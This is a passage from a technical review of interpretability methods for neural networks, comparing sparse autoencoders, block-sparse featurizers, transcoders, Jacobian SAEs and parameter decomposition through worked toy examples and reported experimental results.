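In the first version, blocks beat single directions at every width and sparsity tested. In the second, single directions were sometimes best. Block sizes near the best one also scored almost as well, and the researchers trusted the general advantage of blocks more than any exact size. Each comparison held the number of units fixed, so a dictionary with blocks of three had three times as many directions as the SAE it was compared with. The bit count accounts for the extra directions and values, but a stricter test would compare the best block dictionary with the best SAE of any width.

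A second measurement also points to small blocks, since even the values in a 16-dimensional block were concentrated in about three dimensions on average. The blocks also joined features that earlier work had found in pieces. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, individual neurons and SAE latents each respond to curves within a narrow range of orientations, while one 16-dimensional block covered every orientation. In SDXL, an image generator, adjusting the values within a block for pretzels changed the kind of pretzel the model drew, so variation within at least some blocks affects the output.

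Block-sparse featurizers still minimise squared error with a limit on active units, but each unit is a block of directions instead of a single direction. They therefore keep the incentive to merge features that occur together, and in one respect strengthen it. If two unrelated features are each a single direction and each active on 10 per cent of inputs, they use an average of 0.20 active blocks per input in separate blocks and 0.19 in one shared block of two directions, with no error. For "starts with E" and "elephant", sharing a block lowers the average from 0.12 to 0.10, the same saving as absorption.

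Sparse reconstruction also can't identify the two original directions within a shared block, because rotating the block's axes changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active blocks. Researchers could use Engels and colleagues' irreducibility test to check whether a block holds one surface or two separate features. Description length can also help, because it includes the bits needed to encode both values whenever the block is active, but the training loss does not include those bits.

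All these results for blocks come from vision models. *Structuring Sparsity* suggests that blocks would probably suit language badly, because its features may be hierarchical or change over time, and argues that each kind of data needs a unit that matches its geometry. A unit that matched a curve would avoid splitting it into separate directions, but it would not show whether the model uses the curve.

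## Structure in the activations versus structure the model uses

An SAE learns from the activations of one layer, which do not show how later layers use them. Sharkey and colleagues list this as a limitation of SAEs. SAEs find directions in activation space, but the mechanisms researchers want to understand lie in the weights and nonlinear steps that act on activations. For the wider problem, they cite Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, who argued in 2025 that decomposing one layer in isolation will probably yield features of the activations rather than features of the model.

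Chughtai and Bushnaq distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations are any set of variables that explains the statistical structure of a layer's activations. One way to make this precise is to look for the set that describes the activations in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the variables along which the model's own computation is organised. To define these, Chughtai and Bushnaq represent the whole model as a graph in which each feature is a node and an edge joins two nodes if one helps to compute the other. The model's features are the ones that make this graph simplest, with few edges and with separate modules for circuits that do different things. This test is stricter than asking whether the model uses a variable, because it compares whole sets of variables.

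They give four examples in which the two kinds of feature differ.

### Curves in the data

Suppose a model takes two numbers, x and y, and computes some function of them. The point (x, y) always lies on a complicated curve in the data, but the model does not use this relationship. An SAE trained on these activations can learn latents that each cover a small part of the curve. These latents may be easy to describe, but they reflect the process that produced the data rather than the model's computation. If a researcher moved the point off the curve, the model would apply the same function as before.

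Text contains far more regularities than a finite model can learn to use, and many of them remain in the activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude that explaining all the structure in the activations could be harder than explaining the model. Sharkey and colleagues report that the latents an SAE finds depend on its training text. SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats have them. This fits Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument but does not prove it, because Peng and colleagues' theory predicts a similar dependence even if every latent is a feature of the model.

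In the second example, the model does use the curve, which winds through ten dimensions, but divides it differently from an SAE. The SAE tiles the curve with 500 latents, while the model uses 100 directions that are coarser along most of the curve and much finer in a few places that matter for its output. At the input to its first layer, GPT-2 small has a similar curve that encodes each token's position in the text.

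Suppose an SAE spreads its latents evenly, so that each covers 0.2 per cent of the curve, while the model devotes 50 of its 100 directions to a crucial 5 per cent. Outside that stretch, each of the model's directions covers 1.9 per cent of the curve, and a researcher could recover it by grouping nine or ten latents. Inside it, each direction covers only 0.1 per cent, so one latent spans two cases that the model treats differently, because the SAE's training loss did not favor narrower latents there.

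### Coloured shapes

The third example has four objects: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Later layers read colour and shape separately. Suppose that each activation is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, and that these four directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A dictionary can have one latent for each object, or one for each colour and each shape. If all four objects are equally common, the two compare as follows:

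| | One latent per object | Separate colours and shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 4 | 4 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of values | 1.41 | 2 |
| Bits per activation, at 7 bits per value | 9 | 18 |

The combined latents are sparser by every measure, although the model has no variable for "red square". An ordinary encoder can compute the red-square latent by adding the readings along red and square and subtracting a threshold, so that the result is positive only when both are present. Changing λ does not alter the ranking, because both dictionaries reconstruct the activations without error and so have none to trade against sparsity. Limiting the dictionary's width does not alter it either, because both dictionaries have four latents. A decoder offset changes the L0 values but not their order. If the offset equals the activation for a blue circle,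 three combined latents for the other objects give an L0 of 0.75, while two separate latents, for "red instead of blue" and "square instead of circle", give an L0 of 1.

Sparsity can favour the separate latents in larger cases. A commenter took the argument to be that SAEs find only combinations, and the reply gave a counterexample with two sets of nine features and an average of three active in each. A dictionary of all 81 combinations has an L0 of 3 × 3 = 9, while a dictionary of the 18 separate features has an L0 of 3 + 3 = 6. By this count, combinations are sparser only if one of the sets has fewer than about two active features.

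The count assumes that a combined latent is active whenever both of its parts are. If exactly three features of each kind were active, an ideal encoder could pair them off and use only three combined latents. But it would have to choose among six equally good pairings, which a one-step encoder probably cannot do. When the two numbers differ, the features cannot all be paired one to one. The separate features also fit into a much smaller dictionary. So the counterexample probably holds for ordinary SAEs, though perhaps not for every possible sparse code.

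Even where the separate features are sparser, the model might use the 81 combinations because they suit its later computation better. Sparsity therefore does not track use, and selecting for it can wrongly favour either the separate features or the combinations. Some of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied are a real example, since they track quantities that the model uses on a large share of tokens.

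### One useful direction among ten

In the fourth example, the model creates structure as a by-product. A layer receives a number x and has to output x². Each of its ten neurons computes a function of the form ReLU(ax + b), and the layer adds their values with suitable weights. The activation has ten dimensions, but the next step uses only one direction, given by the output weights.

Three neurons are enough to see the effect. Let them compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), with output weights 1, 2 and 2:

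| x | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 |

The output depends only on the inner product of the activation with (1, 2, 2), so replacing (3, 2, 1) with (5, 1, 1) still gives 9. Yet if the four inputs are equally common, the direction of greatest variance accounts for 95 per cent of the variance and lies 36 degrees away from (1, 2, 2). The first neuron always has the largest value, so no activation points along (1, 2, 2), and fitting a dictionary to the data gives no reason to include that direction.

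Anyone who looks at the output weights will find this direction immediately, so Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a larger case. A layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons, and writes the results to 10,000 dimensions. Each neuron then takes part in 20 functions on average. The functions occupy overlapping ten-dimensional subspaces, and only one direction in each may matter. An SAE would divide these subspaces into many latents. Each latent would seem related to the right task because it is active when its function is in use, but the latents would interact with the next layer in a very complicated way.

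### What zero error would not fix

Better reconstruction does not solve the problem in any of the four examples. Both dictionaries for the coloured shapes already have zero error, and a dictionary that covered the ignored curve perfectly would too. For the curve in ten dimensions, enough active latents could remove the error without bringing the dictionary any closer to the model's 100 directions. Splicing the reconstruction into the model would then leave the model's loss unchanged.

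In the fourth example, low error is the wrong aim, because to reconstruct the three neurons exactly, an SAE must represent variation that has no effect on the next step. A reconstruction that kept only the mean and the component along (1, 2, 2) would leave 36 per cent of the variance unexplained, but the output would not change.

Zero error would settle a different worry, that the SAE has lost information the model needs.

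### Testing whether the model uses a latent

After training an SAE, researchers can change its latents one at a time and keep those that affect the output as expected, so they do not have to rely on activations alone. This would show that the model doesn't use the latents for the ignored curve, at least if the researchers compared each change with a suitable control.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) provide evidence that the model uses the structure some latents capture. They used the model's weights to find latents whose directions promote a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they removed 100 of these latents per layer, each on the text where it was most active, and measured the change in the score of the token it most promotes. Depending on the layer, the median change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared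 with 0.02 to 0.13 for other latents of matched size. The coherent latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs.

These latents clearly contribute to the output. But the test partly guarantees its own result, because removing a vector that points towards a token should lower that token's score. It also covers only a minority of latents, about a quarter on average in Gemma. Liu and Deng stress that the others may have roles that no list of tokens would reveal, such as changing which earlier positions the next attention layer attends to.

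Other latents predict behaviour without controlling it. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) searched for latents that are active when two Gemma 3 models answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. They screened out latents that tracked the prompt's wording, the topic, or the letter or order of the answers, then changed the remaining candidates one at a time. Changing candidates on the question or the answer options shifted the model's preferences more, and corrected more errors, than changing random active latents. However, the chosen answer rarely changed, and the same latent could push towards the right answer in one format and away from it in another. They also adapted an existing method for finding latents tied to errors. The latents it found predicted errors and had large effects on the scores at the final token, but 95.5 per cent of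 them failed the screen for formatting and content artefacts.

A single successful edit is weak evidence of a latent's general role, because the same edit can have different effects elsewhere. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) therefore examines whether an edit has comparable effects in different contexts. It allows that a latent could make a coherent contribution even if it does not always push the output in one direction. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines the problem that an edited activation may be unlike any the model produces itself. The response can then seem to confirm a hypothesis without showing how the model handles ordinary inputs. Interference also makes edits harder to interpret, because an edit along one direction changes what later circuits read along overlapping ones.

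The wrong set of latents can pass even a flawless intervention test. Removing the red-square latent deletes both the colour and the shape and changes the output accordingly. Swapping it for the blue-square latent changes the colour and leaves the shape alone. The combined latents pass both tests even though the model uses only colour and shape, not their combinations. In the example with three neurons, removing the first neuron's value of 3 lowers the output from 9 to 6, although the next step does not use that neuron as a separate variable.

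### Comparing directions with their mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, designed a test that bears more directly on this problem. They reasoned that a model which computes with features in superposition has to suppress interference, so it should respond more to its own feature directions than to mixtures of them. They turned activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B gradually towards a chosen direction, keeping their length fixed, until the second-to-last layer responded strongly. Then they did the same with mixtures of two directions and fitted the results to

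(a/a₁)^p + (b/a₂)^p = 1

Here a₁ and a₂ are the amounts of each direction needed alone, and a and b are the amounts needed when both are present. If p is 2, the model gives the two directions no special treatment. If p is higher, a mixture needs a larger push than either direction does alone. For two equally sensitive directions mixed equally, the push must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large:

| Directions | Average p | Extra push for an equal mixture |
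|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 6% |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 4% |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.05 | 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | under 1% |
| Random directions | 2.03 | under 1% |

Lee and Heimersheim had compared how strongly the model responds to different directions. This test adds a comparison with mixtures, so it can identify a special direction even if the model is not unusually sensitive to it. The difference between latents and controls is clear but small. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. Latents that only approximate the model's features could therefore produce the observed value. But the toy network differs a lot from a language model, and the test covered only the 33 most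 active latents in one SAE.

In principle, such a test could show whether the model uses colour and shape as its variables in the coloured-shapes example, or the objects themselves. Measured from the average activation, "red instead of blue" and "square instead of circle" are two perpendicular directions. The red square lies along their sum and the red circle along their difference. If the model uses colour and shape, the object directions are mixtures and need a larger push to affect the later layers. If it uses the objects, the colour and shape directions are the mixtures and need the larger push. The activations are identical in both cases, so only the response of the later layers can distinguish them.

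A high p is not enough to identify a feature, though. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also note that the model's resistance to small changes may have a cause other than error correction. Chughtai and Bushnaq would add that using such tests to choose the latents means no longer decomposing activations in isolation.

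### Readable but not the model's own

Another reply is that the SAE's variables may differ from the model's, but that this doesn't matter much. One commenter argued that most of the value of SAEs comes from giving people a description they can read. On this view, knowing that a model represents red squares is useful even if it handles red and square separately, and far better than not knowing which concepts it represents. The researcher's job is then to translate the model's own language into one people understand.

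Chughtai and Bushnaq's side answered that the same defence would work for individual neurons. A list of neuron values is perfectly faithful, and every direction the model uses is a combination of neurons. If a researcher has to study the later layers to find the right combinations, the decomposition has left the main task undone. The commenter replied that latents might be readable, unlike neurons, but doubted that current SAEs capture all of a model's concepts in a readable form.

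This defence works well for the coloured shapes, where "red" is "red square or red circle" and nothing is lost. It is much weaker for the ignored curve, where a readable latent describes something the model does not act on. A person monitoring that latent could be misled, as with the deception latent in Heimersheim's strategy games.

Researchers still need some data. Another commenter pointed out that someone who knew every weight of a classifier that separates A from B could not say whether the classifier was safe without knowing what A and B are. The weights show how the model uses a variable, but the variable's meaning depends partly on the inputs it responds to.

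### Are both descriptions legitimate?

Some defenders go further and say there may be no single correct level of description. They argue that "red square" and "red circle" together contribute whatever "red" contributes to a later variable, so describing the model in terms of objects does not misrepresent it.

This is true for inputs like those in the training data, but the descriptions can differ on other inputs. Suppose the SAE's training data contained no red circles, and it has latents for only the other three objects. Its best reconstruction of a red circle activates the red-square and blue-circle latents at half strength each. This misses half of the activation's squared length and wrongly indicates that a red square and a blue circle are present. Separate latents for colour and shape reconstruct the red circle exactly and correctly predict that the model will read it as red and as a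 circle.

The descriptions also differ in simplicity. With ten colours and ten shapes, a later circuit that reads only colour needs ten connections from separate latents and 100 from combined ones. But a model could contain circuits that respond to a particular combination, as in the example of the thousand animals. Then neither set would give the simplest graph for every task, and Chughtai and Bushnaq's definition might not identify a unique set of features. People also chose simplicity as a criterion, and a trained network need not be organised in the simplest way.

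Defenders of Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument agreed with a critic that the four examples are not conclusive. The examples are small constructions and do not show how often such cases occur in language models. The critic described current practice as a bet that researchers can decompose each layer separately and repair the result later, by merging some latents, adjusting others and discarding those that reflect only the data. That could work for the coloured shapes, where merging "red square" with "red circle" gives "red". It would be much harder for the layer with 80,000 functions, where the direction that matters may be missing from the dictionary and the existing latents would be little help in finding it.

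## Training objectives that use the model's computation

Researchers can use the model's computation to train a dictionary, instead of repairing the dictionary afterward. The smallest change is to train the SAE to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. Other methods predict a layer's output from its input, or decompose the model's weights instead of its activations.

### Training on the model's output

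An end-to-end SAE has the usual encoder and decoder, but its loss contains no reconstruction error. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, splice the reconstruction into the model during training, hold the model's weights fixed, and minimise

L = KL divergence between the original and spliced predictions + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

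The training objective doesn't reward this SAE for representing variation that the later layers don't use. It also doesn't reward the SAE for correcting the model's mistakes, because the target is the model's own predictions rather than the real next token.

Splicing is no longer an independent test, because the SAE trains on it. Braun and colleagues reply that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a model's performance anyway. But the reconstruction can also produce the right output through a different computation from the model's. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along a direction p, and a later neuron adds one point to the score for "Paris" for each unit along p. Another neuron, which is normally active in other contexts, adds three points for each unit along a perpendicular direction q. A latent along p needs a value of 3 to produce the right score,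 while a latent along q needs only 1. The L1 penalty therefore pushes the SAE towards q, which the model was not using.

A second version of the loss discourages this by adding the squared distance between the original and spliced activations, averaged over the later layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so replacing 3p with q leaves a squared error of 10 in the following layers unless one of them removes it. But the residual stream also carries variation that the model doesn't use, so this version partly rewards the SAE for keeping that variation.

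The researchers compared three SAEs with similar splice costs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small:

| What the SAE must match | L0 | Latents in use | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Ordinary SAEs still performed worse when they had wider dictionaries or twice the data, so many of their latents seem to represent structure that has little effect on the output.

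The SAE trained only to match the model's output produced much larger errors at every later layer than the ordinary SAE, and different seeds gave quite different latents. Both results suggest that it reached the output through computations in the later layers that differ from the original model's. Training the SAE to match later layers' activations as well largely removed both problems. The latents were at least as interpretable as ordinary ones on an automated test, but end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

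### Changing the model to suit the SAE

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) keeps the SAE fixed and trains the model instead. It adds a correction to the model's weights, so that Wx becomes Wx + ABx, where A and B are thin matrices with few parameters. Training adjusts only A and B, to bring the adapted model's predictions with the SAE close to the original model's predictions without it.

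On public SAEs for Gemma 2 models, 15 million tokens of this training removed 30 to 55 per cent of the increase in loss caused by inserting the SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, the method reached the same loss as an end-to-end SAE 3 to 20 times faster. On Llama-3.2-1B it was 2 to 10 times faster, although the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss. With seven SAEs inserted at once in Llama-3.1-8B, the method reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats.

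The SAE probably doesn't explain the original model any better after this training. If only the layers after the SAE change, every activation has the same code as before. Splicing in the reconstruction raises the loss less because the later layers have learned to work with it. For example, suppose two features usually occur together and the SAE has a latent for only one of them. The adapted layers can learn to respond to that one as if both were present, which improves the predictions but leaves the other feature missing from the dictionary. Chen and colleagues found that adapting just the next layer achieved 88 per cent of the gain from adapting all the later ones, which would be consistent with a fairly simple correction.

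Adapting every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including those before the SAE, raised the best SAEBench score for separating concepts such as gender and profession from 0.448 to 0.526. Scores for absorption and automated interpretability barely changed. These scores describe the adapted model's activations, since the SAE no longer receives the original ones.

The researchers acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some purposes. With the SAE inserted, the adapted model's later activations are slightly closer to the original's than the unadapted model's are. A developer who deployed the adapted model with the SAE in place could also study the system in use. But anyone investigating the original model would still have the same incomplete dictionary.

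### Predicting what a layer does

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it receives a layer's input and has to predict that layer's output. Researchers usually train transcoders on feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, add a linear shortcut and call the result a skip transcoder:

f(x) = D · TopK(Ex + c) + Sx + b

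Training minimises the squared distance between f(x) and the layer's real output. Each latent stands for a piece of computation that adds something to the output when the input contains a certain pattern. Input variation that has no effect on the layer's output doesn't help the prediction, and neither do by-products inside the layer. In the earlier example of a layer that computes x² with ten neurons, a transcoder has to predict x² but not the neurons' values. It may still build x² from different pieces than the model does.

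Paulo and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs trained on the layers' outputs. On Gemma-2-2B, inserting an SAE raised the model's loss by 1.60 per cent, and inserting a skip transcoder raised it by 0.53 per cent. On Pythia-160M with 32 active latents, the increases were 1.10 per cent for an SAE, 1.23 per cent for a plain transcoder and 0.73 per cent for a skip transcoder, which adds a shortcut. The better fidelity on Pythia therefore came from the shortcut, a dense matrix that the latents do not explain. Plain transcoders still had latents that were easier to describe than those of SAEs. In one test on Pythia, a language model judged whether a description fitted highlighted text, and was right 74.6 per cent of the time for the SAE and 85.4 per cent for the plain transcoder. Absorption was about as common in transcoders as in SAEs.

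Jacobian SAEs, which Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, aim to simplify the connections between latents. They train one SAE on a feed-forward layer's input x and another on its output y, with the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) × (sum of |Jᵢⱼ| over all pairs)

The Jacobian J is a matrix whose entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output latent i changes when input latent j changes. With 32 active input latents and 32 active output latents, at most 1,024 entries can be non-zero on a given token, which makes the penalty practical to compute.

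On Pythia-410M, a moderate penalty made the connections much sparser with little loss of fidelity or interpretability. The Jacobian describes only the effects of small changes, but Farnik and colleagues found that it usually predicted the effects of larger ones too. When they lowered input latents by 1 from a typical value of 2.5, the Jacobian predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly for 97.7 per cent of input-output pairs. The connections were also much sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, and the penalty widened this gap. Automated interpretability scores did not separate trained models from random ones in Heap and colleagues' experiments, so sparse connections are better evidence of learned structure.

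Jacobian SAEs work on one feed-forward layer at a time. Their advantage was small in an independent test. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) ranked the connections between two SAEs by importance, cut all but the most important, and measured the effect on the model's predictions. In a tiny language model, Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5 per cent better than TopK SAEs overall. They did better in the middle two layers and worse in the first and last.

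Fillingham and colleagues propose Staircase SAEs instead, in which each layer's dictionary contains the latents of all earlier layers plus some new ones. These scored about 60 per cent better than TopK SAEs, but only after dividing their scores by the number of possible connections, which is larger for a Staircase SAE. Without that division, they did worse in three of the four layers when tested across feed-forward blocks.

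### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, which carry out the model's computation, rather than from the activations they produce. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used this approach to recover the known mechanisms of several toy models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended it to a small language model using adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

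VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a subcomponent. It maps an activation x to (v · x)u, so its output lies along u and depends only on x's value along v. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, to allow for superposition. Δ is the remainder, so the subcomponents and Δ always add up to the original weights.

The next step is to decide which subcomponents the model needs on each token. Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as unnecessary if removing all or part of it leaves the output unchanged, regardless of how much of the other unnecessary subcomponents is also removed. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as necessary.

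Nobody can try every combination, so a second network looks at the model's activations and predicts a causal importance g, from 0 to 1, for each subcomponent on each token. Training then checks these predictions by multiplying every subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, it can take any strength from 0 to 1, and the output should not change. Δ always has an importance of 0. The loss has five terms:

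| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random masks | Changes in the model's predictions when the values of r are random |
| Adversarial masks | Changes in the predictions when an optimiser picks r to do the most harm |
| Importance | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents and tokens |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens |
| Remainder | The size of Δ |

VPD introduces the adversarial term because random masking rarely produces the most harmful combinations. In the importance term, p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

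The frequency term favors splitting a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs. If the jobs never occur together, splitting them doesn't change the total importance, so the importance term stays the same. The frequency term adds a penalty of about s log₂(1 + s) for a subcomponent that is important on s tokens. The penalty is about 9,970 for one subcomponent used on 1,000 tokens, but only about 8,970 in total for two used on 500 tokens each.

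The network that predicts importance has roughly 540 million weights, judging by its reported dimensions. That is eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. A network this large could compute the model's output itself and encode it in the exact values of g. Bushnaq and colleagues report that training with masks equal to g gives almost perfect but misleading reconstructions, so the loss uses random and adversarial masks.

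### Results on a small language model

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On an average token, 205 were important. The next table shows the model's loss when it runs on the subcomponents without Δ. The last column gives the share of the original training run that reaches the same loss:

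| Subcomponents used | Loss (nats) | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations of a single GPT-4 layer with their SAE's reconstructions, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. VPD covers every layer, but the model it was applied to differs so much in size from GPT-4 that the comparison is rough.

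Results were much worse under adversarial masks. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 when the optimiser had 20 steps to find harmful masks, and 25 when it had 160. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore have a large effect on the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because in superposition many inactive circuits each add a little noise. This noise mostly cancels, but an adversary could keep only the noise that pushes in one direction. They cannot yet say how much robustness is enough, so the definition of importance remains partly open.

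An example with brackets shows why the adversarial test is useful. After the text "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. A circuit of only 14 subcomponents also predicted the bracket when everything else was off, but it failed completely under adversarial masks. A larger circuit was then built that withstood such masks. Removing this circuit's subcomponents for layer 1's attention output from the original model lowered the probability to 0.015. The same removal in the circuit itself predicted this drop only under adversarial masks, where the probability fell to 0.021. When the masks equalled the importances, it stayed at almost 1.

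On the feed-forward layers, VPD had a better trade-off between fidelity and sparsity than transcoders when each method used its usual loss, but only VPD was trained on the model's output. The advantage disappeared when the transcoders were too. Transcoders trained this way on the original model's activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 nats when tested on those activations. Similar transcoders raised it by 2.9 to 3.5 nats when each received the errors of the transcoders before it. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats in every version of the test. Like the end-to-end SAEs, the transcoders had learned to produce the right output in a way that did not carry over to other conditions.

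To test whether VPD is useful in practice, the researchers edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. Ordinary low-rank fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers had also picked the task because the model had subcomponents devoted to it, so the edit is weak evidence that VPD makes models easier to change.

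### Which failures remain

Sorting the methods by the earlier failures shows that each one fixes something different. Many of these entries follow from the form of the loss and not from an experiment:

| Method | Mixing of correlated features | Disagreement between runs | Unused structure | Curves cut into pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end SAE, output only | Remains | Worse | Mostly removed | Remains |
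| End-to-end SAE, later layers too | Remains | Similar to ordinary SAEs | Partly removed | Remains |
| Low-rank adaptation | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Transcoder | Remains | Remains | Removed where the layer ignores it | Remains |
| Jacobian SAE | Remains | Unknown | Remains | Remains |
| VPD | Partly removed | Remains | Mostly removed | Probably removed |

The coloured shapes show why mixing persists. A dictionary of objects, such as red squares, and a dictionary of separate colours and shapes both preserve the model's output exactly, so end-to-end training still favours the objects, which need fewer active latents. The Jacobian penalty doesn't prevent mixing either. Suppose a layer passes colour and shape on to separate output latents. For a red square, the separate input latents have one connection each, both of strength 1, for a total of 2. A single red-square latent,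 with a direction of length 1, has two connections of strength 0.71, for a total of 1.41. The penalty favours the combined latent because it adds up the connections on one token at a time, without counting how many the whole dictionary needs.

VPD does reject subcomponents for whole objects in this case. Each would read colour and shape together and write the correct output for both. On a red square, only the red-square subcomponent should be important. But the red-circle subcomponent also reads "red", so a mask that turns it on adds half of its output, giving too much red and some circle. Separate subcomponents for colour and shape avoid this error because those for blue and circle read exactly zero on a red square.

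Absorption, however, can pass. Suppose that the weights read "starts with E" along e and write a, and read "elephant" along p and write b, where e and p are perpendicular and have length 1. The same matrix has two decompositions:

W = aeᵀ + bpᵀ = a(e − p)ᵀ + (a + b)pᵀ

In the second decomposition, the first subcomponent gives (e − p) · (e + p) = 0 on the word "elephant", so it is needed only on other words that start with E. Both decompositions are exact and give the right output under every mask. The second needs 0.10 parts per token instead of 0.12, as in the earlier SAE example, so the loss is lower for the decomposition with absorption.

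The two examples differ because a subcomponent has no threshold. It outputs zero only if the activation is perpendicular to its reading direction. A red square plus a blue circle gives the same vector as a red circle plus a blue square, so no direction can give a nonzero value for one of the objects and zero for the other three. Such directions do exist for "elephant" and the other E words. In a real model, which has far more features than dimensions, exact zeros should be rare, and this may limit absorption.

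VPD is much less prone to splitting than transcoders are. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, 6,500 to 7,000 stayed in use each time. The number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. This test would not detect the absorption in the elephant example, because both decompositions there have two subcomponents.

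They also matched each part of a smaller decomposition to parts of a larger one. Fifty-seven per cent of the latents in a small transcoder had more than one match in a larger one, compared with 2.7 per cent of VPD subcomponents. That comparison is weaker because VPD subcomponents from different runs rarely resemble each other closely.

The closest matches between VPD runs with different seeds had an average cosine of 0.52 for reading directions and 0.48 for writing directions, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained on each layer's output reached 0.81, but those trained on the model's final output reached only 0.44. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, disagreement between runs would not be a fault in the method, but no single run could be said to have found the model's features.

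Curved features have not been tested as directly. An end-to-end SAE can place its latents more densely where the output depends most on the position along a curve. This handles uneven use but still cuts the curve into pieces. VPD should avoid cutting up a circle, because two subcomponents can read the circle's whole plane, while a dozen that each handled one arc would interfere when the masks turned them on together. But other pairs of axes in the plane would work equally well, and no pair identifies the circle itself. Grouping subcomponents, as block-sparse featurizers group directions, would keep the plane in one unit. VPD has a procedure for grouping them, but the researchers rarely used it.

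### Why expect a short description?

All these methods except low-rank adaptation, which takes a sparse dictionary as given, reward explanations that use few parts at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that networks are modular, meaning that different inputs use different parts of the computation. They argue that otherwise nobody could divide a network into separate functional units.

Even if the premise holds, the loss may reward the wrong kind of simplicity. The researchers want a short description of the computation, including its nonlinear steps. VPD instead measures how many simple pieces of the weights each token needs, which they call "merely a proxy measure", and they have no reason to believe their version of it is the best. They justify the frequency term by arguing that frequently used weights need more precision to keep the total error low, but they arrived at its form largely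 by trial and error.

The paper's own counterexample shows that sparsity achieves little by itself. Like an SAE with one latent for every activation, it has a separate component for each training input, which reproduces the model's output on that input and is unimportant on all others. The masks rule out this lookup table because turning on the other components ruins the output. Most of the evidence therefore comes from these interventions, and sparsity is only used to choose among the decompositions that pass them.

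One reason to make that choice is practical. Farnik and colleagues compare a computer function that takes five arguments with one that takes 32,000, which nobody could reason about. This is a reason to look for short explanations, but not to believe that the model itself is organised that simply. A better reason is that training itself seems to produce some sparsity, as suggested by the sparser connections in trained models and by Garg and colleagues' argument about interference. Neither implies that the sparsest decomposition is the right one.

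A short description would deserve more trust if it correctly predicted the effects of edits not used to train it, because a description with few adjustable parts is less likely to do this by luck. But this test cannot show which decomposition is right in the elephant example, because both describe the same matrix and so make the same predictions about any change to it.

Chughtai and Bushnaq's criterion, the simplest graph of connections, favours the original decomposition only if an earlier layer is taken to write e and p separately. The original then needs two connections between the layers, and the absorbed version needs three. But the earlier layer's weights can also be rewritten, with one subcomponent that writes e + p for elephants and another that writes e for other E words. In that case the absorbed version also needs only two connections, and the criterion favours neither.
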